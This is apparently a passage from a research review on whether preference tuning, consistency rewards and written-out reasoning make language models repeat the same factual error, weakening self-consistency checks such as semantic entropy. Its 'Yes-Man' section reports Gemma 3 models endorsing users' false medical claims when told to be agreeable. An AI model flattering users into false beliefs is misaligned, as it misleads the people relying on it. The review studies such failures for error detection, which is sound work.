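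The added reward helped the check, but it needs known answers. It also gives no training signal when all the samples share one wrong answer. *DEEPO* (2026) notes the same limit for ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

The method also depends on the balance between the two rewards. Yu and colleagues prove that when a model gets nearly everything wrong, the agreement reward alone favours answers that are as varied as possible, with no incentive to find the right one. They therefore increase the agreement reward's weight gradually during training. Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 19% to 27% with both rewards, and to 31% with the ground-truth reward alone.

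### The missing experiment

None of the studies trained a model with a consistency score as the reward, without using known answers, and then measured how well a consistency check still found the model's factual errors. The table lists what each study measured after training.

| Study | Model that supplied the training signal | Measured after training |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Unchanged Llama-1-7B | Right and wrong claims; no AUROC |
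| Chen and colleagues | Original model, then the trained one in round two | Supported claims and consistency score; no AUROC |
| Tjandra and colleagues | Original model, before training | Right and wrong answers, AED; no AUROC |
| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy of the original | Precision and recall of the monitoring probes; no consistency check |
| Yu and colleagues | Model in training, plus known answers | AUROC of semantic entropy |

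Their main results also don't include the share of errors that are self-consistent. Even the AUROC gains that Yu and colleagues report don't establish this share, because AUROC can rise when right answers become more uniform and the wrong ones stay the same.

The experiment would not be hard to run. It needs several thousand short factual questions with known answers. The experimenters would train three copies of one model on half of the questions, for the same number of updates. The first copy would be rewarded for agreement among its current samples, the second for agreement with samples from a frozen copy of the original model, and the third, for comparison, for matching the known answers. For the first two copies, the experimenters would use the known answers only for grading.

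Before and after training, they would collect sixteen answers per question from each copy, as Tan and colleagues did. That would be enough to replace the invented numbers in the audit table with real ones and to calculate the AUROC of semantic entropy. They should do this separately for the half of the questions used in training and the half held out, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time only on questions it was trained on. A detector not used in the reward, such as a probe, would show whether the remaining errors are hard to detect in general or only with a consistency check.

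The original model would also need testing at lower temperatures, because training that only concentrates probability on existing answers could have much the same effect as lowering the temperature. Comparing the two models at the same single-cluster rate would show whether the trained model's consistent answers are more or less reliable than those the original could already give.

With 1,000 questions, the error rate among consistent answers in the invented audit rises by only about 1.8 standard errors, which could be chance. With 4,000 questions, the same rise would be about 3.5 standard errors. The experimenters should track each question to find where any new self-consistent errors came from.

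## Sample diversity before and after preference tuning

Preference tuning contains no reward for consistency, yet a model's answers to one prompt usually vary less after this stage than before it.

Preference tuning can make a model's samples less diverse, but this weakens a consistency check only when the model gives fewer different wrong answers to a factual question. Losing different wordings of the same fact or different opinions on a contested topic does not weaken the check.

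### How small preferences become near-certainties

In RLHF, the raters' choices train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The standard assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the gap between their reward scores, r_A − r_B, is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model on the KL-penalised objective that He and colleagues analysed, but with the reward model's score in place of the majority vote. The exact solution to this objective multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty.

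Suppose the model starts out giving A and B equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A.

| Penalty weight β | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 3,300 | 99.97% |

The model matches the split in the raters' preferences only if β is 1. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used 0.05, a value they took from earlier work and their own trials. At that weight, a modest majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the model. DPO aims at the same solution. Real training stops short of the exact solution, and rescaling the scores changes the effective weight, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

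Whether this hides errors depends on what the raters know. On the railway question, raters who can look up the date will prefer the right year, and the model's answers will converge on it. Raters who can't look it up may choose at random, which makes the reward gap between the years zero and leaves the model's guesses as varied as before. But a reward model rarely gives two answers the same score. A gap of 0.05, which corresponds to raters choosing 1952 over 1954 about 51% of the time, multiplies the odds of 1952 over 1954 by 2.7 when β is 0.05. That gap may reflect only a familiar-looking number or noise in the reward model, rather than any evidence of when the railway closed.

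### Varied wording and varied opinions

Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF. They used Llama-1-7B on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For each of 500 inputs, they drew sixteen outputs at temperature 1 and measured their variety in three ways:

- the number of distinct word sequences, corrected for length;
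- the distance between sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together;
- how often the outputs contradict or imply one another, according to a smaller model trained to judge this.

RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for the same input. It also made outputs for different inputs more alike, though less strongly and only on some measures. The RLHF models generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of input than the fine-tuned ones, so Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and diversity.

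The comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, so it isolates the effect of RLHF better than a comparison with a base model would. But both tasks have many good responses. Sixteen summaries of one post can emphasize different points and all be accurate, and a check that groups responses by meaning would wrongly flag them as inconsistent. On such tasks, less variety could make a consistency check more useful.

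Later studies mostly concern the same kind of loss. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reviews this literature and lists less variety in models' vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, and a narrower range of concepts. The work it cites links these changes to weaker creativity and to output that reflects human diversity less well. These losses matter, but they don't show whether a model will repeat a false date in ten out of ten samples.

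### Which training stage narrows the answers

Olmo 3 has public versions from every training stage, which lets researchers track diversity through training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 and measured diversity mainly by the distance between sentence embeddings.

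Two lines of Olmo 3 go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The Think line learns to write out its reasoning, using about 2.3 million examples that two other models produced. The Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model and trains further on data from more varied sources, without the written-out reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage, on average and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions.

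| Model line and test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Think, TruthfulQA | 34% | 21% | 21% |
| Instruct, TruthfulQA | 93% | 45% | 33% |

In the Instruct line, DPO removed about half of the remaining variety in answers to TruthfulQA. In the Think line, fine-tuning had already removed most of the variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which came from two similar models and covered a narrow range. DPO then had little left to remove, because its preferred and rejected answers were both close to what the model already wrote. Preference tuning therefore isn't the only stage that narrows answers, and comparing a base model with a finished one can't show how much each stage contributed.

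A third group of models was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. These models kept 93% of the variety on average, and the version trained on maths kept almost all of it on TruthfulQA. They were less accurate, though, scoring 50% to 61% on the GSM8K word problems, against 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model.

On GSM8K the narrowing mostly looks like a benefit. A single attempt by the base model was right 56% of the time, but at least one of its sixteen attempts was right on at least 94% of the problems. The Think model gave those right answers reliably.

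Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate diversity lost through the removal of errors from diversity lost among correct answers, using six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the distance among all sixteen outputs, then among only the correct ones. If the second distance falls almost as much as the first, the model's correct answers have become less varied. The share of the loss that persisted among correct outputs was 83% on a test of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on the maths tasks, and below 10% on one coding test. They attribute the rest to the removal of errors.

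This split can't settle the question for error detection. Suppose a model gives nine right answers and seven different wrong ones, and after training it still gives nine right answers but repeats one wrong answer seven times. The distance among all outputs falls and the distance among correct outputs doesn't change, so the method counts the difference as removed errors, even though the model still gives seven wrong answers.

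Embeddings also capture short factual differences poorly, because sentences that differ in one number can be very close in embedding space. For example, Karouzos and colleagues made the final Think model answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning. Its accuracy fell by 18 points and the contradiction score for its outputs rose from 0.70 to 0.87, but the embedding distance only rose from 0.051 to 0.052. They conclude that the model was producing varied wrong answers that the embedding distance did not capture.

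Their one observation about repeated errors is that, on TruthfulQA, the most common of sixteen answers was less accurate than the single answer at temperature 0 for all models. They attribute this to models converging on the misconception that a question was designed to test. That may well happen, but this result is weak evidence for it. If all sixteen answers were the same, they would normally match the single answer and have the same accuracy. The gap therefore suggests that the sixteen answers varied, and it also appeared in the base model, whose answers varied most.

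### Single-cluster rates in *The Alignment Tax*

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured agreement among sampled answers with consistency checks in mind. The preprint, by one independent researcher, tested compressed versions of open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For most comparisons, Liu drew ten samples for each of the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA, at temperature 1 with a limit of 40 tokens. Liu grouped two answers if they shared at least 40% of their two-character sequences. Answers linked through a chain of such matches were also grouped together.

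| Model | Stage | Single-cluster rate | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned, then DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO and reinforcement learning added (Tulu-3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

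Two other instruction-following models had rates of 5.5% (Llama-3.2-3B) and 1.0% (a different tuned version of Mistral-7B). Liu concludes that preference tuning, and DPO in particular, makes models repeat themselves across samples, and that semantic entropy is useless on the affected questions. Changing the sampling settings doesn't remove the large difference between the two Qwen models. In a test on 50 questions with five samples each, the tuned model's rate was 62% at temperature 0.3 and still 38% at 1.5.

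The two Qwen models differ in much more than preference tuning. The instruct model also went through fine-tuning and other training, and it has learned to answer questions directly. A base model may digress, and each digression can form its own group. Liu inspected the base model's answers and describes them as factually meaningful, but gives no count. Qwen's developers haven't released an intermediate version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 27.5-point difference comes from preference tuning.

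The Mistral versions separate fine-tuning from DPO, and the effect of DPO there is small. The rise from 1.5% to 4.0% is a change from three questions to eight out of 200, which could be chance. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 in fine-tuning and by about 0.6 again in DPO, so the results don't single out DPO as the cause. In the Llama versions, the average rose from 9.02 to 9.31 during the stage that included DPO.

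These differences suggest that the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. Zephyr's developers used DPO on 60,000 preference pairs from one dataset. Tulu-3's developers used several kinds of data, corrected for the tendency to prefer longer answers, and added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The task may matter too. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found notably higher entropy during RLHF in creative writing and role-play, where the reward model had no known answer to compare with, than in maths, coding and logic.

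### How the grouping method changes the rate

The single-cluster rate depends on what counts as the same answer. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions that Liu used, the instruct version of Qwen3-14B had a rate of 40% when answers were grouped by overlap in two-character sequences and 79% when they were grouped by sentence embeddings. Liu calls the 40% figure conservative. But on the 200-question subset, where character overlap gave 28.5%, grouping by mutual implication, the method Farquhar and colleagues used for semantic entropy, gave 6.0% to 9.0%, depending on which model judged the implications.

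Character overlap can group together answers that contradict each other. "The railway closed in 1952" and "The railway closed in 1954" each contain 25 different two-character sequences and share 24 of them, an overlap of 92%. Liu's method would put them in one group, although one of them must be wrong. Grouping by embeddings can cause the same mistake. Character overlap also separates paraphrases, especially long ones. When Liu raised the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens on 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8%.

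Liu checked the embedding result with a second, unrelated embedding model on 50 questions. The two models gave rates of 78% and 92%, which Liu takes as independent confirmation. However, their group counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.033). If both models were measuring repetition, they should find it in largely the same questions.

The threshold figures also contradict one another. Requiring more overlap before merging two answers can only lower the single-cluster rate. But in the main text, the rate rises from 28% to 40% to 55% as the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, while in the appendix it falls from 59% to 28.7% as the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.6. One of these must be a mistake. Until someone repeats the measurements, the direction of the Qwen result is more credible than its size.

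None of these rates measures correctness. In Liu's example of a single-cluster question, which asks what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, all ten samples correctly answer that they pass through the body. If most of the new single-cluster questions are like this one, tuning has made the model more reliable without weakening self-consistency as a check. Liu leaves the link between repetition and correctness to future work, so we can't tell from this study whether tuning led to more errors among consistent answers.

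### What token entropy still detects

Liu also tested token entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about each next token within one answer. It takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities, but the user needs access to them. On the 40% of questions with a single group of answers, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 and semantic entropy had exactly 0.5.

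The 0.5 follows from how the questions were selected, since they all have a semantic entropy of zero and every comparison is a tie. A model would get 0.5 on questions chosen this way whether it knew nearly all the answers or repeated nearly all its mistakes.

The 0.603 is a real measurement, though it shows only a weak signal. A small Llama model graded the answers, and it agreed with TruthfulQA's reference answers on 77% of a subset, so the true figure could be somewhat different. Token entropy was also not much better than sampling overall:

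| Detector, on all 790 questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token entropy, from one answer | 0.599 |
| Similarity between the main answer and five samples | 0.588 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by character overlap | 0.548 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by embeddings | 0.542 |

With answers grouped by mutual implication, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51 on the 200-question subset. At most 9% of the questions had a single group under this method, so the uniform answers that Liu blames don't explain the result. The samples disagreed on the other questions, but their disagreement wasn't a useful sign of errors. A likelier reason is the choice of test. TruthfulQA collects misconceptions, which Farquhar and colleagues exclude from what their method can catch, and semantic entropy may do just as badly on it with a base model. Liu reports no AUROC for a base model, so it is unclear whether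 tuning lowered it.

Liu attributes the surviving signal to DPO suppressing the differences between answers while leaving most of the uncertainty within an answer. In the Mistral versions, average token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, a drop of 34%. Average semantic entropy across the same three models fell only from 2.170 to 1.897, a drop of 13%. The base model was close to the ceiling of 2.30 for ten samples, so the measure may have missed part of the drop. Even so, results from the only models with both measurements don't support the explanation. However, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect token-level variety and variety between outputs differently, so the two need not change together.

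On GSM8K, where errors tend to come with visible uncertainty, token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.724 for Qwen3-14B. Response length reached 0.849, and adding token entropy barely improved on that.

### Calibration after RLHF

In 2023, OpenAI reported that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that its calibration got worse after further training that included RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, treats this as a general risk and describes the probabilities of RLHF models as skewed towards the more likely answers.

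Poor calibration doesn't have to hurt error detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model's confidence is too high everywhere but still higher on right answers, rescaling can fix the calibration. Liu found this with token entropy on TruthfulQA, where a curve fitted to graded examples cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.182 to 0.021. Such rescaling can't turn a weak detector into a good one. Liu didn't measure the base model's calibration here either.

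Preference tuning can weaken a consistency check more than a method that reads probabilities, because the check uses only a few samples. In a hypothetical test, a calibrated model gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on half of the questions and is right on 50% of them. On the other half, it gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 and is right on 90%. Tuning then multiplies the odds of every top answer by the same number, whether or not the answer is right.

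| Odds multiplied by | Ten samples all agree, uncertain half | Ten samples all agree, confident half | Error rate among consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before tuning) | 0.1% | 35% | 10% |
| 10 | 39% | 90% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% | 30% |

The most likely answers are the same in every row, and 70% of them are right. The order of their shares doesn't change either, so someone with exact probabilities could still tell the two halves apart. With only ten samples, this gradually becomes impossible, until consistent answers are no more reliable than any others.

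Asking a model whether its answers are true is no substitute for measuring self-consistency. In Liu's test, Qwen3-14B judged 89.7% of its own TruthfulQA answers to be true, although only 41.9% were correct, and its judgments had an AUROC of 0.427, worse than chance. Liu also cites evidence that instruction tuning can improve the confidence models express in words, so results for one kind of confidence don't carry over to another.

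### Counting different wrong answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, measured the loss of diversity in final answers, which is the loss that matters most for error detection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on maths problems with a ground-truth reward, and counted how many different final answers each model had given to each problem so far. For comparison, they drew the same number of samples from the original model without training it. They kept a separate count for unsolved problems, where every answer so far had been wrong.

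On unsolved problems, models gave fewer different answers during training than before it. The question-by-question theory predicts no change, because a ground-truth reward gives no signal on problems the model never solves. Song and colleagues infer that as the model learns to settle on one answer to problems it gets right, it also does so more on problems it gets wrong. A ground-truth reward may therefore not be entirely safe for the consistency check in practice, though it looked safe in theory.

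It is unclear how much this loss of diversity weakens a self-consistency check. Song and colleagues counted answers over a whole training run, with eight new samples per problem in each pass through the data. A model that gives twenty different wrong answers instead of thirty has lost variety, but ten samples from it would probably still disagree. The check depends on the share of samples that give the most common wrong answer, which they don't report. The trained and untrained models also solve different problems, so the comparison covers different sets of unsolved problems.

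Their training rewarded correct answers, not preferred ones. For RLHF and DPO, the evidence on wrong answers remains indirect. Kirk and colleagues studied tasks without a single right answer, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all outputs and among correct ones, and Liu didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Mistral, Llama and Olmo 3 versions from each training stage are public, so anyone could sample them on short factual questions and count how often the wrong answers agree.

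## How often released models repeat the same error

Tan and colleagues counted how often wrong answers agree, though only in finished models. They tested nine open instruction-following models: five from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from Meta's Llama series, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and SciQ, a science dataset.

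Each model first answered at temperature 0, and Llama-3.1-70B compared the answer with a reference answer. A manual check of 300 of these judgments found one mistake. Tan and colleagues dropped refusals, then compared each wrong answer with fifteen more samples from the same model at temperature 0.5, using a smaller model to judge whether the meanings matched. They used these comparisons to classify each error as self-consistent or inconsistent.

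The counts depend on the number of samples and the temperature. The number of self-consistent errors fell steeply as Tan and colleagues added samples, then levelled off after about ten. Temperature may matter more. Suppose a single token settles the answer, and at temperature 1 the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and the chance that all fifteen samples repeat it rises from 4% to 40%. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1, so their method would catch some errors that are self-consistent at 0.5.

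### Counts by model size

| Model, on TriviaQA | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
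| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues report that inconsistent errors fall sharply as models grow, while self-consistent errors stay level or rise slightly. This fits their SciQ results better than their TriviaQA results. On TriviaQA, self-consistent errors rose steeply with size among the smallest models, peaked at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and were 21% to 26% below that peak in the largest models. Inconsistent errors fell by more than half between the peak size and the largest.

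The low counts for the smallest models don't mean they are safer. A model with 1 billion parameters is probably unsure of nearly everything, so its guesses vary. It also probably refused more often than the 3-billion-parameter model, since it gave fewer wrong answers in total and is unlikely to know more trivia. The counts leave refusals out.

### How detectors do on each kind of error

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each test mixed correct answers with only one kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models and two question sets.

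| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, tested on the question set it was trained on | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, tested on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

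Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. Two of its eight scores are slightly above 0.5. No score could exceed 0.5 if the same samples and grouping had been used both to select the errors and to score them, so the scoring presumably used fresh samples or a different grouping.

The probes are more informative because they read the model's activations at the last token of the answer instead of comparing samples. Their AUROC was 0.06 to 0.14 lower on self-consistent errors when tested on the question set they were trained on. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's own activations may not be enough to detect these errors. That seems a little strong, since scores of 0.75 to 0.86 show that the activations still carry a good deal of information about errors that comparing samples misses completely.

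A detector's overall score depends on the mix of errors. If its AUROCs on self-consistent and inconsistent errors are measured against the same right answers, its AUROC on all errors is their average, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.52 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on inconsistent ones, which gives about 0.84 overall. If those two scores also held for the other Llama models, the overall score would be 0.90 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.79 for the 70-billion-parameter one, even though the larger model makes about half as many errors.

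### Adding a second model's activations

In an earlier version of the paper, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The published version compares Qwen2.5-7B with five other models and finds overlaps of 5.4% to 28.7%. These figures understate how many mistakes the models share, because an error doesn't count if a model repeats it in only fourteen of fifteen samples.

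Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to build a better detector, which they call a cross-model probe. It works as follows:

1. The original model answers the question, and a probe on its activations gives an error score, s_M.
2. A different model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer. It generates nothing.
3. A separate probe on the verifier's activations gives another error score, s_V.
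4. The final score is (1 − λ) · s_M + λ · s_V, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen on held-out data.

On self-consistent errors, the verifier raised the AUROC by an average of 0.06 when the probes were tested on the question set they were trained on, and by 0.08 on the other set. The gains were about half as large on inconsistent errors.

Part of the improvement may come from using a model that knows more. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the ordinary probe scored 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Adding Qwen2.5-72B raised this to 0.869, but the best λ was 1, so the combined detector did not use Qwen2.5-7B's activations. With Llama-3.1-70B as the verifier, the verifier's probe alone scored 0.874 and the combination scored 0.879.

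The small verifiers give better evidence that combining models helps. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models each scored about 0.81, slightly below the original model's probe, but adding either one raised the score to 0.84 or 0.85. So a verifier can help even when it is no better informed than the original model.

The method needs graded answers to train the probes. Tan and colleagues also trained and tested each probe with only one kind of error, but a real user would face both kinds at once without knowing which was which. However, the verifier reads only text, so that half of the method could work on a commercial model whose activations users can't access.

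### Why model size can't identify the cause

The count covers nine instruction-tuned models and no base models. A larger model has usually learned more from pretraining, and its tuning may differ too, so the counts can't show whether self-consistent errors come from pretraining, tuning or both. They also don't track individual questions. Llama-3.1-70B's 3,819 self-consistent errors could be on questions that the 8-billion-parameter model also got wrong every time, on questions where its answers varied, or on questions it got right.

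They also don't measure erosion, which is about the error rate among consistent answers. Calculating that rate requires the number of consistent right answers, and Tan and colleagues report only errors. The rate probably fell from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.1-70B. The larger model made about 1,000 fewer self-consistent errors and about 10,700 fewer errors in total, and it presumably gives consistent right answers to many of the questions it no longer gets wrong. If so, someone who trusts only consistent answers is better off with the larger model, even though the consistency check misses a larger share of its errors.

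Tan and colleagues do not settle on a cause for the repeated errors, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training. In one of their examples, a model asked for the lightest widely used structural metal repeatedly answered aluminium. The right answer is magnesium, but several blogs and articles say aluminium. Another model confused the new moon with the full moon.

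Misconceptions in pretraining text could produce the whole pattern without any contribution from later training. Suppose nine in ten documents that answer a question give the same false answer, and a base model matches that proportion. If a single token determines the answer, the model would give the false one with probability 0.99 at temperature 0.5, and all fifteen samples would repeat it 83% of the time. A larger model fits its training text more closely, so it should learn common falsehoods more firmly. It should also learn a greater number of rare facts, which turns some inconsistent errors into right answers.

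*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports poor results for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA. With five samples per question, the average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. The paper argues that this happens because models inherit human misconceptions and state them confidently. That is plausible for questions chosen to invite misconceptions, but tuning, or anything else that makes wrong answers nearly as uniform as right ones, would produce the same numbers.

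The small overlap between models is weak evidence against common misconceptions as the main cause of self-consistent errors. Models trained on similar web text should often repeat the same falsehoods, but Qwen2.5-14B shared only 14% of Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on TriviaQA. The evidence is weak because the larger model may answer correctly or repeat the misconception less consistently. A better test would compare base and tuned versions of one model on the same questions and count the wrong answers that become unanimous. The comparisons in the previous section did not do this.

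### A small test of agreeable models

Preference tuning may also teach models to agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Yes-Man*, an anonymous manuscript, tests whether semantic entropy can detect the resulting errors. It uses 30 prompts that contain a false claim and a social reason to accept it. In one, a chief surgeon asks the model to confirm that teaching a three-chambered heart is valid.

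The researchers ran the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3 and sampled five responses of at most 20 tokens to each prompt. When told to be "submissive and agreeable", the smaller model endorsed the false claim on about 93% of prompts and the larger one on about 70%. When told to seek the truth and correct false premises, both models rejected the claim on all 30 prompts. Semantic entropy was zero on at least 24 of the 30 prompts in every condition, so it could not distinguish endorsements from corrections.

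This experiment is best read as a case report. The instructions came close to ordering the models to agree, and the models could evidently give the right answer when asked differently. The experiment included no base model or earlier checkpoint, so it doesn't show that tuning caused the agreement. It also grouped answers by sentence embeddings, which can put contradictory answers in the same group.

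The comparison of detectors is even weaker. The manuscript proposes asking again with the truth-seeking instructions and flagging any answer that flips from endorsement to correction. This catches every sycophantic hallucination only because the manuscript defines one as such a flip. The manuscript also reports that semantic entropy caught 20% of the larger model's hallucinations, but this figure counts all 30 prompts as hallucinations, although the model endorsed only about 70% of the claims.

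### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, and their samples may reach the same answer for different reasons. A check that compares only answers would miss this. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model names the headquarters of a company founded by Robert Smith. Three of the four answers are New York, but each is based on reasoning about a different company.

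Their method, RACE, has a small model reduce each chain of thought to its essential steps. It then adds up four scores:

- how often the sampled reasoning contradicts the main answer's reasoning;
- how much the sampled answers vary;
- how poorly the main answer's reasoning predicts the sampled answers;
- what share of the people, places and other entities in the original reasoning disappear from the shortened version.

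In tests on seven reasoning models and four sets of factual questions, with five samples per question, RACE had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.80 on the six models for which it could be computed.

This gap overstates the value of examining the reasoning. SINdex, a variant of semantic entropy that also accounts for how similar the answers within each group are, uses only the answers and scored 0.65 to 0.89. RACE scored between 0.02 lower and 0.07 higher than SINdex.

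The results are also mixed on whether consistency checks work worse on reasoning models. Semantic entropy scored 0.10 to 0.20 lower on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than on the ordinary instruct model of the same size. SINdex scored higher on the reasoning model for two of the four question sets and lower for the other two. The method of grouping answers seems to matter about as much as the model.

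Wang, Su and colleagues don't separate self-consistent from inconsistent errors, and they don't report RACE's AUROC separately for questions where all the answers agree. On those questions, RACE can help only if the reasoning behind repeated wrong answers differs from the reasoning behind repeated right ones.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) comes closer to measuring repeated errors. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of thought, so Althoubi could compare the two modes without changing the weights. Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five sets of maths, science and general questions, sampling eight answers per question at temperature 0.6.

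Althoubi's index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong, with four giving one answer and two giving another. Of the 15 pairs of wrong answers, 6 + 1 = 7 match, so the index is 0.47. The index rose with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Reasoning also makes the model right more often, so its remaining errors could be on harder questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the index rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions. Most of these increases were individually too uncertain to rule out chance, so the evidence is that all nine comparisons showed one.

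Reasoning also cut the average share of questions that a model got wrong in more than half its samples from 37% to 14%. Agreement between samples became slightly less useful for finding the remaining errors. On the four question sets outside the main maths set, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one. Users therefore get far fewer errors, but the remaining ones are more likely to repeat across samples. The weights didn't change, so this effect comes from writing out reasoning, not from any particular reward during training.

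### Commercial models

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often answers with high agreement were wrong. For a graduate computer science assignment, 53 people each drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family at temperature 1. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the sample sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement on the same questions in only 62% of the sample sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Although GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini, it was slightly less accurate overall (48% against 52%).

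The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the smaller model, and both had 48% accuracy. Some of the consistency probably comes from a tendency to choose certain answer positions. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the drop is uncertain with so few questions.

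Ding also ran a small test on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA-Diamond questions. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers. Ding couldn't control the temperature in this test, and the models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer.

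These figures are close to what someone using a consistency check needs to know, but they compare different models, not one model before and after training. Ding suggests that preference tuning could make a model concentrate on one answer without making it more accurate, but doesn't test this. The 80% threshold also includes answers that a stricter check would flag. If a model gives the same wrong answer exactly 80% of the time, ten samples would all repeat it only 11% of the time.

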